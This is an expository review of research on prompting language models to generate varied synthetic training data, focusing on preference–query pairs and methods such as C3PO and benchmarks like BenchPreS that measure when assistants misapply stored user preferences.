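*Data Generation Using Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Li, Bonatti and colleagues, 2024) compared five prompts on six tasks, including classifying the sentiment of film reviews, the emotions in tweets and the topics of news articles. GPT-3.5 wrote 1,000 items for each task and prompt. One prompt had only the task description, and another added a topic from a list of 500. The other three added one, three or five examples from a pool of 100 real ones. The researchers then trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on each set and tested it on real data.

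The bare prompt produced the least varied data, and the worst models on four of the six tasks. Prompts with a topic usually produced the most varied data. When the models trained on generated items alone, the best results generally came from prompts with a topic or one example, so three or five examples weren't reliably better than one. With the 100 real items added to the training data, the topic prompt did best on three tasks and prompts with several examples did best on two. Variety in the generated data also mattered less, since the real items supplied some variety too.

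Li and colleagues suspect that examples help most with subjective material such as tweets and product reviews. Preferences are also subjective, so examples may help there too.

The results on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, show that a prompt can improve variety but spoil the data in another way. Many of the generated questions contained words such as "only" or "significant" that hinted at the answer, which was usually no. A model could learn to look for these words instead of using the passage, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 reword the questions to resemble online searches. The table shows the number of questions with these words and the trained models' F1 scores, averaged over the two answers. Guessing would score about 0.5.

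| Prompt | Telltale questions per 1,000 | F1 | F1 after rewording | F1 with 100 real items added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 11 | 0.71 | – | 0.73 |
| Topic | 230 | 0.19 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| One example | 131 | 0.38 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Three examples | 90 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Five examples | 57 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.75 |

After rewording, the topic prompt's data scored 0.77, the same as 1,000 real questions. But the telltale words can't be the whole explanation, because 208 of the reworded topic questions still contained them. Rewording removed most of these words from the sets made with three and five examples, yet those sets' scores fell slightly. Whatever the exact flaw was, a measure of diversity would not have detected it. Adding 100 real items to the training data largely fixed the problem.

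Preference–query pairs could have a similar flaw. If a generator tends to open its queries with "I'm planning a trip", a student model may learn to apply a preference only when a query begins that way.

Examples both help and constrain a generator. A language model predicts each word from everything in its prompt, so any feature the examples share becomes more likely in the output, whether or not the developer wanted it. In the peanut pair, only the unstated clash between the preference and the query is essential, but a single example doesn't distinguish it from incidental details such as the allergy. Adding a pair about ride-sharing helps because the two pairs share little besides the clash.

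Rotating the examples also helps, but only to a point. A pool of 100 examples yields about 75 million different sets of five, but every set draws on the same 100. Self-Instruct partly avoided this by adding instructions the model had generated to the pool.

A developer may also want examples to control difficulty. Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026), in *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, tested this with open models of 4 to 27 billion parameters, on tasks such as sentiment analysis and part-of-speech tagging. They compared a bare prompt, a prompt with two fixed examples, a prompt with examples from easy, ambiguous and hard groups, and a prompt that explicitly asked for ambiguous items. To measure how easily a model learned each item, they trained a classifier and recorded the probability it gave the correct label y for the text x at each of T steps:

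$$\gamma(x,y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t(y\,|\,x)$$

The researchers measured the average of each item's probabilities during training (0.7 for an item that gets 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9) and how much those probabilities varied. Neither measure changed consistently with the prompt, even when the prompt asked for ambiguous items. These models also commonly produced near-copies, and the researchers often had to generate 3 to 25 times as many items as they needed.

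This casts some doubt on prompts that simply ask for harder preference–query pairs. However, a pair that is hard for a classifier to learn won't necessarily expose an assistant that ignores preferences, and larger generators may follow such requests better. A developer would still be wise to measure the violation rate afterwards, as PrefEval did, instead of relying on the prompt.

Examples alone may also add little to what a capable student already knows. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026), models trained on data they had generated from a few examples improved by only 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points on average across four reasoning benchmarks. The paper's method estimates which skills a model lacks, such as algebra or scheduling, and names them in the prompt. It raised the average by 1.8 points for one Qwen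 model and 2.0 for another. But the method also makes unlikely words more probable during generation and selects questions on which the model is unsure, so not all of the gain can be attributed to the topic details. For preferences, the equivalent would be generating more pairs on the topics where the student fails most often.

### Choosing examples to match real data

*Seed-Coder* (2025), which describes a family of coding models, notes that generated instructions tend to be complete and well structured, while real prompts are more casual and varied. The models' developers therefore had instructions rewritten in randomly chosen styles.

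Ren, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Few-shot LLM Synthetic Data with Distribution Matching*, used real examples to address this more systematically. Their method, SynAlign, first gives every real item an uncertainty of 1. It picks the item with the highest uncertainty, along with its nearest neighbours in embedding space, and uses them as seed examples. It then sets their uncertainty to 0, lowers that of similar items, and picks again. This avoids using most of the calls on the most common kinds of text.

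The generator first summarises the attributes of the examples, such as subject and writing style, and then writes new items from that summary rather than directly from the examples. This improved accuracy by less than one percentage point on two datasets, compared with doing everything in one step.

Finally, SynAlign gives each generated item a weight and resamples the set according to these weights. It chooses the weights ω to minimise

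$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\,\Big\lVert \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\theta\cdot e_i \;-\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\omega_j\,\theta\cdot e'_j \Big\rVert^2$$

where the e's are embeddings of the N real items, the e′'s are embeddings of the M generated ones, and θ is a random direction in the embedding space. Suppose that 30% of real queries are fragments such as "thai food near me", but only 5% of generated ones are. The two shares would match if each fragment had a weight of 6 and every other query a weight of about 0.74.

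Weighting can't add a style the generator never produced. The formula also compares only averages, so medium-length queries could appear to match real data made up of very short and very long ones.

The researchers added the generated items to full sets of real training data, which left little room for improvement. On Amazon reviews, a BERT classifier scored 82.0% when trained on real data alone. Adding a random selection of SynAlign's items left the score at 82.0%, while adding the weighted selection raised it to 83.8%.

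Ren and colleagues also applied the method to search queries in Huawei's app store, where generated queries had differed too much from what users type. The method identified habits such as entering part of an app's name or misspelling it. In a one-week trial, a search model trained partly on the generated queries earned 2.9% more revenue per thousand impressions than one trained only on real queries.

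This result is encouraging for the queries in preference–query pairs. Matching whole pairs to real traffic is harder, because few real queries conflict with something the user has said. A test set matched to ordinary traffic would lose most of the pairs with high violation rates.

### Several items per call

Requesting several items at once is an easy way to get more variety, since the generator can then avoid repeating what it just wrote. El-Hajjami and Salinesi (2025), in *Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation*, compared generating one item per call with generating 20. They had GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, write software requirements for four classification tasks, with 500 items per label. They then trained BERT classifiers on the results and tested the classifiers on real requirements.

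With 20 items per call, average similarity fell by 22–28% and a measure of repeated phrases fell by 25–28%. The F1 score for recognising security requirements rose from 0.33 to 0.76, and the scores on two of the other tasks rose by 16 and 11 percentage points. The score on the fourth task rose by only 6 points, less than the variation between training runs. The two prompts were also worded somewhat differently, because the longer one had to ask for a list.

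The researchers then had a model revise the prompt repeatedly to make the items in each batch as different as possible. This made the wording more varied on every task, but the trained classifiers improved on only some tasks. With preference–query pairs, optimising for diversity alone could do more harm. Adding a query about tax returns to a set of restaurant queries would raise the diversity score more than adding another restaurant query, even if the tax query were paired with a peanut allergy, which is irrelevant to it.

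Requesting 20 pairs at once is probably still worth trying. A generator that has already covered vegetarians, gluten and peanuts in its response has to produce something else, although the next call could start with vegetarians again. Pairs are also longer than single requirements, especially with explanations like PrefEval's, and the last few in a long response may be less carefully written.

### Attributes, keywords and documents

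*Large Language Model as Attributed Training Data Generator* (Yu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) is the classic study of topic details. The researchers used a simple prompt to ask ChatGPT for a news article, review or forum post in a given category. Their attributed prompt added details such as subtopic, length, style and location. They chose these details with ChatGPT's help and combined them at random for each call. They then trained BERT classifiers on the output and tested them on real text in 23 to 50 categories. In the table, similarity is the average cosine similarity between items in the same category.

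| Dataset | Accuracy: simple | Accuracy: attributed | Accuracy: real data | Similarity: simple | Similarity: attributed | Similarity: real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 75.5% | 81.3% | 83.8% | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Amazon | 57.3% | 66.1% | 82.2% | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Reddit | 53.5% | 63.3% | 84.2% | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| StackExchange | 42.9% | 49.0% | 67.6% | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.20 |

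Adding attributes to the prompt improved accuracy by 6 to 10 points and made items in the same category less alike, though real data was still better on both measures. The prompt with attributes also matched the simple prompt's accuracy with 5% of the simple prompt's budget.

Much of the benefit came from changing the attributes between calls. Accuracy usually fell when the researchers fixed one attribute and varied the rest. A fixed prompt that combined the best single value of every attribute did clearly worse than prompts with random values.

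Attributes also seem to have helped more than examples in this study. ProGen, a method that puts the most useful generated items back into the prompt as examples, reached 77.1% on the New York Times data and 58.4% on Amazon. With attributes added, it reached 80.9% and 66.4%, about the same as with attributes alone.

The method made generated articles in the same New York Times category less alike, but it made articles in different categories more alike, probably because all categories drew on the same locations and styles. Average similarity across the whole set therefore rose from 0.135 to 0.182, compared with 0.122 for real articles. A set of preference–query pairs would have the same problem if every topic used the same few user profiles.

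Attributes can also conflict with the item they describe. Yu and colleagues removed subtopics that fitted more than one category, which raised accuracy on the Amazon dataset by over four points. A preference generator would need to catch conflicts such as a strict vegan asking for tips on curing ham.

More varied data isn't necessarily more realistic. When news articles were generated with the simple prompt, a classifier placed 68% of them in North America and under 1% in Africa. The attributed prompt spread articles fairly evenly across regions, but real New York Times articles also lean heavily towards North America.

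In a later test of attributed prompts, Ren and colleagues measured how far the points in the generated data would have to move to match the real data. For film reviews, adding attributes reduced this distance from 0.192 to 0.037, but a BERT classifier's accuracy stayed at 92.6%. For news articles, attributes nearly doubled the distance, from 0.047 to 0.091, and accuracy rose slightly, from 94.0% to 94.4%. Accuracy improved much less than in the 2023 study because these classifiers also trained on the real data.

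These studies probably overstate how much topic details would improve preference–query pairs. Most of ChatGPT's articles on a topic such as tennis are already valid, so their main weakness is repetition. Preference–query pairs are harder to get right. They need an unstated clash between the preference and the query, and attributes such as location or length don't explain how to create one. Examples may therefore matter more for pairs than they did for news and reviews.

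Keywords take less work to prepare than other topic details, because nobody has to write a list of attributes. In *Self-Boosting Large Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write a user's request from three keywords. In training, two keywords came from the real request and the third from an unrelated one, so the model learned to ignore words that didn't fit. To generate new requests, the researchers took three keywords at a time from random web paragraphs. In a sample of 1,000, the requests were less similar to one another than those in samples from three other datasets, including Self-Instruct. However, the generator had also trained on 18,000 varied requests, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of that training from the effect of the keywords. A developer who only prompts a model might see a smaller benefit.

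Keywords drawn from one paragraph would be more useful for generating queries than for generating preferences. Words such as "hostel", "ferry" and "visa" suggest a travel question, but they don't suggest why the usual answer would be wrong for a particular user.

In *From Real to Synthetic*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave a model a web document, had it invent a user with a motive for asking something related, and then had it write the user's request. They also included worked examples based on real requests. A Llama model trained on a million of these requests won 18.9% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a model judges answers to general requests, compared with 9.1% when trained on ten million items from GenQA, an earlier synthetic dataset. The researchers also filtered their requests for difficulty and quality, so the improvement isn't due to the prompts alone.

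Inventing a person with a motive resembles how RealPref derives preferences from life events, but the last step, writing the request, would need to change for preference–query pairs. In one of the researchers' examples, a medical researcher wants a better thyroid test because the current one has limitations, and the request restates the method, the samples and the limitations. This detail suits an ordinary instruction, which should be complete, but in a preference–query pair it would put the preference in the query.

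### Where more detail stops helping

The benefit of describing topics in the prompt depends on what the data is for. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, studied probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. Four generators wrote conversations to train probes that detect high-stakes situations, detect harmful replies, or check whether a reply follows the user's instruction. A general prompt gave a definition and one example. A detailed prompt also described the kinds of conversation in the test, and each call asked for one kind.

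Each score is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. With 590 samples, adding detail to the prompt raised the instruction-following score by 0.14 to 0.18 for three generators and by 0.03 for the fourth. The score for high-stakes situations rose by 0.03 to 0.11. The score for harmful replies rose by at most 0.03, and fell by 0.03 with one generator.

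The reason for the difference seems to be whether one kind of conversation prepares a probe for others. A probe trained on one kind of high-stakes situation typically scored 0.98 on the others. For instruction following, where the kinds include unjustified refusals and replies that contradict a document, the figure was 0.80. Checkervarty offers a rough formula for how many times more samples a mixed set needs than a set of only the relevant kind:

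$$R = 1 + 2(K-1)(1-T)$$

K is the number of kinds, and T is the average score of a probe trained on one kind and tested on the others. With 20 topics and a T of 0.9, R is 4.8. The formula's result was within a factor of two of the measured value on most of the test sets.

Following a preference is a form of instruction following, so this is some of the more relevant evidence for broad topic coverage. A student model that learns to avoid peanuts in restaurant recommendations may not learn to avoid silicones in makeup. The exact numbers won't carry over, because training an assistant to write answers is very different from training a probe. The detailed prompt also described the test, which developers can't do when they can't predict what users will ask.

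Long descriptions weren't always necessary. When a prompt covered only one kind of conversation, a one-sentence description scored within 0.03 of the full detailed set in eight of 14 cases. Prompts a model wrote from real samples raised some scores by up to 0.23, which suggests that details taken from real data are more useful than longer descriptions.

Diminishing returns are clearer with personas. The idea behind PersonaHub was that a billion different personas would lead to equally varied data. *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting* (Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan, 2025) compared two sets of requests generated from PersonaHub's personas with two sets written by people. One measure was how much each set shrank when compressed, since repetitive text compresses more. The human sets shrank by factors of 2.5 and 2.6, and the persona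 sets by 2.8 and 3.2. The persona sets also did worse on the four other measures.

The researchers then tested the effect of detail in personas by having models answer 100 creative-writing prompts as 100 different personas, using a short and a detailed version of each. A short persona might be a PR manager, and the detailed version a PR manager who knows about press releases for influencers. On a measure of varied phrasing, DeepSeek-V3 scored 3.15 with no persona, 3.23 with short personas and 3.26 with detailed ones. Limiting the length of its answers without using a persona raised the score to 3.32. Llama 3.3 70B scored about 2.85 with either kind of persona and 2.87 with none. Longer writing prompts tended to make the answers from short and detailed personas more alike, perhaps because specific instructions leave less for the persona to influence.

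These results are about wording, mostly in answers. A detailed profile may be useful if it leads the generator to write a preference it wouldn't have written otherwise, but a measure of phrasing would largely miss this.

Detail can also make generated people more realistic without making their language more varied. *DeepPersona* (2025) describes a method for building much longer profiles. When models used these profiles to answer a standard personality test as citizens of various countries, their answers deviated 17% less from real results than those of ordinary simulated citizens.

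*NeMo Data Designer* (2026) describes NVIDIA personas based on official census statistics instead of web text. It reports that the Japanese company NTT DATA used them to expand 450 legal examples into more than 138,000, and that training on the result raised a model's accuracy on legal questions from 15.3% to 79.3%. The gain shows the value of the expanded dataset, but there was no comparison with personas from another source. Census data can keep a generator from making every user a young professional in a large city, but it doesn't measure how many of those users hate historic hotels.

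## Matching queries to preferences, including queries where the preference should not apply

Once a developer has a user preference, they need to find queries for it. A query that reveals the preference is useless. An unrelated query can't show whether the assistant follows the preference, but it can show whether the assistant applies it outside its scope, an error researchers call overgeneralization or over-personalization.

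### Three queries for one allergy

Suppose the user with a severe peanut allergy makes three requests on different days:

- "Which Thai restaurants do you recommend?" is in scope, so the answer should take the allergy into account.
- "Can you translate this satay recipe for my neighbour?" is a near-scope query. It looks related to the allergy, but the translation should keep the peanuts, and an assistant that replaced them with cashews would be making a mistake.
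- "How do I reset my router?" is out of scope, and an answer that brought up peanuts would be strange.

Out-of-scope queries are easy to find, since almost any request will do. Near-scope queries are harder, because the usual ways of matching texts don't separate them from in-scope queries. A model that isn't told about the allergy will nearly always leave the peanuts in the translation, so a judge that only checks for peanuts would give this pair as high a violation rate as the restaurant pair. Embeddings may not help, since a satay recipe could well be closer in meaning to a peanut allergy than a question about restaurants is.

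Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that similarity worked badly as a filter in *PersistBench*, a test of how assistants use stored facts about users. When models saw every stored fact, they let irrelevant ones distort the answer in 50% of the tests for that error, and failed to make full use of relevant ones in 20% of a separate set of tests. When models saw only facts whose cosine similarity to the query was above 0.6, the failure rate for irrelevant facts fell to 0%, but the rate for relevant facts rose to 97%, so the filter had removed nearly everything useful as well.

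### Generating all three kinds of query with C3PO

*RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky et al., 2024) introduced C3PO (Contextualized Critiques with Constrained Preference Optimization), an early method for generating both queries where a preference applies and queries where it doesn't. It starts with one sentence of feedback, such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." The aim is to fine-tune the model to follow the feedback without a reminder in every prompt, but only where the feedback applies.

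GPT-4 first writes categories of prompts to which the feedback could apply. It is instructed to make each category slightly broader than the topic of the feedback, so that the category can include both prompts where the feedback applies and prompts where it doesn't. For the topic of direct messages on social media, one category is making plans to meet a friend, which people can also do by phone.

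Next, GPT-4 writes in-scope prompts for each category, then near-scope prompts that fit the category but not the topic. For example, one piece of feedback is to answer specific Python coding questions with only code. A request to write a queue class in Python is in scope, while a question about whether Python or Julia is more popular for language processing is near-scope.

When GPT-4 writes near-scope prompts, it sometimes includes the topic it should avoid, so it has to plan what to avoid, write a list of prompts and then revise the list. In the instructions' worked example, the topic to avoid is the quality of Airbus planes. The first list contains a news story about an Airbus crash caused by poor quality, and the plane is a Boeing in the revised list.

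The out-of-scope prompts are unrelated to the feedback and come from an existing dataset, Open Instruction Generalist. In the experiment, each piece of feedback had 32 categories, 960 near-scope prompts and 960 out-of-scope prompts.

The model then answers all the prompts without seeing the feedback. For each in-scope prompt, it revises its answer to follow the feedback. The researchers pair the revision with the original and label the revision as the better answer. For the other prompts, they keep only the original answer, as an example of behaviour to preserve.

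For the allergy, the restaurant query would get a response pair, and the satay and router queries would get one ordinary answer each. It would be harder to decide which queries the allergy applies to than it is for the emoji feedback, which the user limits to emails to the boss. A user who mentions an allergy leaves the assistant to work out that it matters for some skin creams but not for translations.

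### The combined loss

C3PO trains the model on all three sets at once:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{C3PO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(D_{\text{in}}) + \lambda_1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(D_{\text{out}}) + \lambda_2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(D_{\text{near}})$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(D) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,\log \pi_\theta(y\,|\,x)$$

The first term is the DPO loss on the in-scope response pairs, which teaches the model to favour the revisions over the originals. The other two are supervised fine-tuning losses on the model's own earlier answers to out-of-scope and near-scope prompts. They have no effect on average at the start of training, because the model already answers this way, but they counteract the first term if it begins to change these answers. DPO's β also keeps the model close to the reference model, but only on the prompts in the DPO dataset, so it does not prevent changes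 to an answer about routers.

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how strongly training preserves the model's original behaviour. Stephan and colleagues found that both had to be above zero, and chose 0.2 for λ₁. Raising λ₂ above 0.1 made the model much worse at following the feedback on in-scope prompts and barely reduced overgeneralization, perhaps because near-scope prompts resemble in-scope ones so closely. A stricter constraint, which made the model match the original model's probabilities for every possible next word, also reduced adherence.

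They also derived what the first term would produce if training reached its optimum. If π⁻ is the original model and π⁺ is the same model when prompted to revise its answer, the result is

$$\pi^*(y\,|\,x) \;\propto\; \pi^-(y\,|\,x)\left(\frac{\pi^+(y\,|\,x)}{\pi^-(y\,|\,x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With β = 1, the trained model would answer as π⁺ does. The experiment used β = 0.1, which raises the ratio to the tenth power. If the revision prompt doubles the probability of one answer and leaves another's unchanged, the first gains on the second by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Real training stops far short of this, but the formula shows that DPO tends to exaggerate the difference between revisions and originals. This may be one reason why the change spreads to other prompts when nothing prevents it.

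### What the 2024 experiment found

The researchers tested C3PO on 100 pieces of feedback, all intended to apply only in some contexts. They wrote half themselves and had GPT-4 generate the rest. The student was Mistral-7B, and there were five baselines:

- In-context: the prompt includes the feedback and tells the model to apply it only where applicable.
- In-context with reasoning: the model first explains whether the feedback applies.
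- Distillation: supervised fine-tuning on the in-scope revisions.
- Distillation with negatives: the same, plus original answers to near-scope and out-of-scope prompts.
- DPO alone: C3PO's first term without the other two.

For most of the feedback, GPT-4 compared each answer with the original model's answer to see which followed the feedback better. Fixed rules made this comparison for 14 pieces of feedback on matters such as length. Adherence is the average score on in-scope prompts, from −1 to 1. Unwanted change is the average size of the difference on out-of-scope prompts, from 0 to 1. The overall score is the average of adherence and one minus unwanted change.

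| Method | Adherence in scope | Unwanted change outside it | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| In-context with reasoning | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Distillation | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| Distillation with negatives | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.62 |
| DPO alone | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.71 |

Stephan and colleagues report that C3PO reduced overgeneralization by 30% with adherence comparable to the in-context baselines. The 30% seems to mean percentage points, since the table shows that unwanted change fell by 0.35 compared with the in-context method, a relative reduction of 70%. Adherence fell by 0.11, or about 17%, which is fairly small but not negligible.

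Both parts of the loss helped. Removing the two terms for other prompts, which leaves only DPO, raised unwanted change from 0.15 to 0.52. Replacing DPO with plain imitation of the revisions (distillation with negatives) kept unwanted change just as low, but the model followed the feedback much less where it applied. Surprisingly, DPO alone also had the lowest adherence. The extra terms may have kept the model's answers coherent in general.

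The test was easier than real use in one respect, because its in-scope and near-scope prompts came from the same 32 categories as the training prompts. It doesn't measure how the model would behave in situations GPT-4 didn't generate. GPT-4 also wrote those prompts, generated half of the feedback and graded most of the answers.

In a smaller test, the researchers trained the model separately on two pieces of feedback and added the two sets of parameter changes together. Across ten such combinations, adherence and unwanted change stayed about the same. The researchers left larger combinations to later work, although a long-term user of an assistant might have dozens of preferences.

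### Later training methods

Instead, the major assistants now store facts about a user as text and place them in the prompt of later conversations, as Pulipaka and colleagues describe. This resembles the in-context baseline, which had high adherence but also caused a lot of unwanted change.

*DRIFTLENS* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) follows C3PO in training on cases where information should make no difference. It places irrelevant facts about a user, such as age or occupation, before questions on matters like ethics and careers. It then builds response pairs in which the better answer is helpful, stays undistracted and acknowledges that the fact is irrelevant. These pairs also include the mistake, whereas C3PO only gives examples of behaviour to preserve outside the scope. DPO training on the pairs made the models' reasoning more stable, but the side effects on helpfulness and instruction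 following varied by model.

*Learning to Reason for Multi-Step Retrieval of Personal Context* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning method that uses no scope labels. It compares the rewards for personalised answers with the reward for an answer generated without the user's profile, so the model learns to consult the profile only when doing so improves the answer.

### BenchPreS and its two rates

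By 2026, several research groups had built tests that include situations where a preference shouldn't apply. In *BenchPreS*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) had models write formal messages on behalf of users whose stored preferences suit casual chat. For example, a user who likes jokes and emojis may need to ask a court clerk for more time to file a document.

The test has ten synthetic users, each with about 152 stored attributes. Five of these are preferences, covering the role the assistant should play, style, tone, markers such as emojis or bold text, and a nickname. Each user writes to 39 recipients, each for a given purpose, such as resolving a discrepancy with a tax agent. This gives 10 × 39 × 5 = 1,950 decisions about whether to apply a preference. Three researchers labelled the cases independently and kept only those on which all three agreed. On average, 1.7 of a user's five preferences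 should apply to a given message.

A judge model, DeepSeek-R1, checks which preferences appear in each message. It agreed with people on 89% of 300 messages. The researchers then calculate two rates:

$$\text{AAR} = \frac{\text{preferences applied that should be}}{\text{all preferences that should be}}, \qquad \text{MR} = \frac{\text{preferences applied that should not be}}{\text{all preferences that should not be}}$$

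AAR stands for appropriate application rate and MR for misapplication rate. An ideal assistant would have an AAR of 100% and an MR of 0%.

| Model | AAR | MR |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.7% | 86.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.9% | 53.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 87.6% | 61.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 87.4% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.3% | 41.0% |
| K-EXAONE-236B | 86.1% | 60.3% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 82.9% | 84.6% |
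| Qwen3-32B | 81.5% | 68.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.8% | 58.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.8% | 38.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro applied preferences almost as often where they didn't belong as where they did. With GPT-5.2, the average message contained about 1.5 preferences that belonged and 1.4 that didn't. In one failure, a model introduced a user to a property insurance agent as "Rambo". All ten models could list the stored preferences perfectly when asked, so the errors weren't due to poor recall.

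Yoon and colleagues conclude that models that apply preferences more often where they belong also apply them more often where they don't. The comparison between models supports this only weakly. The correlation between the two rates is 0.49 across the ten models but 0.07 without Mistral 7B, and the four models with the highest rates of appropriate application have misapplication rates from 53% to 86%. Changes within a single model are better evidence. Both rates rose when the researchers turned on explicit reasoning in two model families.

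*PersistBench* also suggests that using relevant facts and ignoring irrelevant ones are partly separate abilities. Among its 18 models, failures to use relevant facts correlated only weakly with misuse of irrelevant ones (−0.38). Claude Opus 4.5 did well on both, with failure rates of 2% and 18%. GPT-4o misused irrelevant facts in only 13% of cases but failed to use relevant ones properly in 53%.

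In BenchPreS, a prompt telling the model to include suitable preferences and suppress unsuitable ones reduced Gemini 3 Pro's MR from 86% to 13% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 53% to 14%, while lowering their AARs by less than four points. GPT-5.2 still misapplied 22% of preferences and DeepSeek V3.2 41%. In the C3PO experiment, asking Mistral-7B to reason about scope cut its adherence by 40%. Newer models therefore appear much better at acting on such instructions, although the two tests differ in many ways.

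### Recognising scope and acting on it

Models often use preferences that they can correctly label as not applying. In *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, Jang, Jun and Lee (2026) asked models only to label each BenchPreS preference as one to apply or suppress. Gemma-4-31B, an open Google model, correctly labelled 99% of the preferences it should suppress. When it wrote the message instead, its answers averaged 9.4 on a 1-to-10 scale for leakage of this kind of preference.

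The researchers traced this to the request for an answer. They measured each decision as the log-probability of "apply" minus that of "suppress". Just telling the model that it would have to write an answer afterwards raised this score, by an average of 3.0 for an 8-billion-parameter Ministral model. That increase multiplies the odds of applying a preference by about 20, turning odds of 1 to 10 into 2 to 1. The model's ability to rank suitable preferences above unsuitable ones barely changed. When the researchers had Gemma decide which preferences to apply in a separate call and then gave it the decisions, leakage fell to 1.1 and Gemma still followed suitable preferences about as well as before.

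A developer could use the same separation when building a dataset, with one model call writing the queries and another labeling whether the preference applies to each. People would still need to check the labels. In early trials, Yoon and colleagues found that model-written labels were inconsistent in cases that depended on context, and their finished test leaves out borderline cases.

*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) found a larger gap between people and models. People correctly identified 86% of the preferences that were irrelevant to a query, compared with 38% for DeepSeek-V3 and 12% for GPT-5. Some of this gap may come from the test format, which also offered a middle option for preferences that are useful but not essential. A model that chose this option for an irrelevant preference was marked wrong, although a cautious assistant might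 reasonably mention the preference in passing.

### Datasets with only in-scope queries

An assistant can do well on PrefEval by applying every preference everywhere, a limitation that Yoon and colleagues note. One reason is that PrefEval filters for high violation rates. A training set with only in-scope queries has the same weakness, because a student that always applies the preference fits the data as well as one that has learned when to apply it. In the C3PO experiment, training with DPO alone led the model to apply preferences too widely.

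Adding random queries would help only a little, because most random combinations are as unrelated as the allergy and the router, and models rarely go wrong on them. When Pulipaka and colleagues randomly swapped the stored facts between their test items, failure rates fell by a factor of 2 to 12. In *OP-Bench* by Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), GPT-4o-mini with simple retrieval scored 78 out of 100 for avoiding needless personal references on unrelated queries, but 59 on "baiting" queries that only looked related to the user. With three more elaborate memory systems, it scored below 50 on both, so models can make needless personal references even on unrelated queries when the memory system keeps supplying personal facts.

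Developers can generate near-scope queries from a preference, as C3PO does, or start with the query. Feng and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write everyday queries first, and then preferences that the answer should ignore, take into account or follow closely, which produced 8,255 pairs. For example, a user who likes music with a strong rhythm might ask for something to fall asleep to. Writing the queries first made them less likely to contain hints about the preferences.

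The right balance between missing a relevant preference and applying an irrelevant one depends on the preference. Missing a taste for emojis only makes an answer less helpful, which is how Jang and colleagues describe a missed preference. But missing a severe allergy could be dangerous, while an unnecessary warning about peanuts takes the user a few seconds to read. C3PO's overall score weights the two errors equally. BenchPreS reports their rates separately, which lets developers choose a different balance for each kind of preference.

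Users may also disagree with the labels. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with their personal information and one without. They preferred the personalised answer in 39% of cases and the other in 42%, even though the model had been told to use the information only where relevant. When the instructions encouraged more personalisation, they preferred the personalised answer in 35% of cases and the other in 49%. Ten participants repeated some of their comparisons three days later and made the same choice only 68% of the time, so a user's own judgement is also an uncertain guide to when a preference should apply.

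## Why generated pairs become repetitive and what restores variety

Each call to a generator starts without the earlier outputs unless the developer adds them to the prompt, so a model that wrote about a peanut allergy on one call has no record of it on the next. With a fixed prompt, the 200th call draws from the same probability distribution as the first, and a few preferences account for much of the probability.

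### How repeats build up

Suppose the generator writes preference k with probability p_k on each call. The chance that n independent calls all miss it is (1 − p_k)ⁿ, so the expected number of different preferences after n calls is

$$\mathbb{E}[D_n] = \sum_k \big[\,1-(1-p_k)^n\,\big]$$

A model might generate each of 20 common preferences, such as being vegetarian or having a peanut allergy, with a probability of 4% per call, and each of 1,000 rare ones with a probability of 0.02%. The common ones would then account for 80% of calls. After 500 calls, all 20 would almost certainly have come up, about 20 times each, while each rare one would have only a 9.5% chance of having come up. The expected number of different preferences would be about 115 (20 common and 95 rare), compared with about 395 if all 1,020 were equally likely.

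Making more calls is also inefficient. Doubling the number of calls to 1,000 raises the total to about 201 distinct preferences. Reaching half of the rare preferences takes about 3,500 calls, and about 2,800 of those would produce the same 20 common ones.

*Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (Lingo and Chhajer, 2026) measured this kind of repetition in GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model. The model wrote five exam questions per call in introductory biology and computer science, with the same prompt on all 200 calls. Of the questions from the last 50 calls, 34% nearly duplicated a question from the first 50 (the cosine similarity of their embeddings was above 0.85). The rate was 8.4% for creative-writing prompts and 4.0% for ideas about sustainable packaging. Each figure comes from a single run.

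The invented distribution above would score 81% by the same measure, so it is more skewed than any of these tasks. Preferences within a narrow topic such as diet may resemble exam questions more than packaging ideas, since a few diets and allergies are far more common than the rest.

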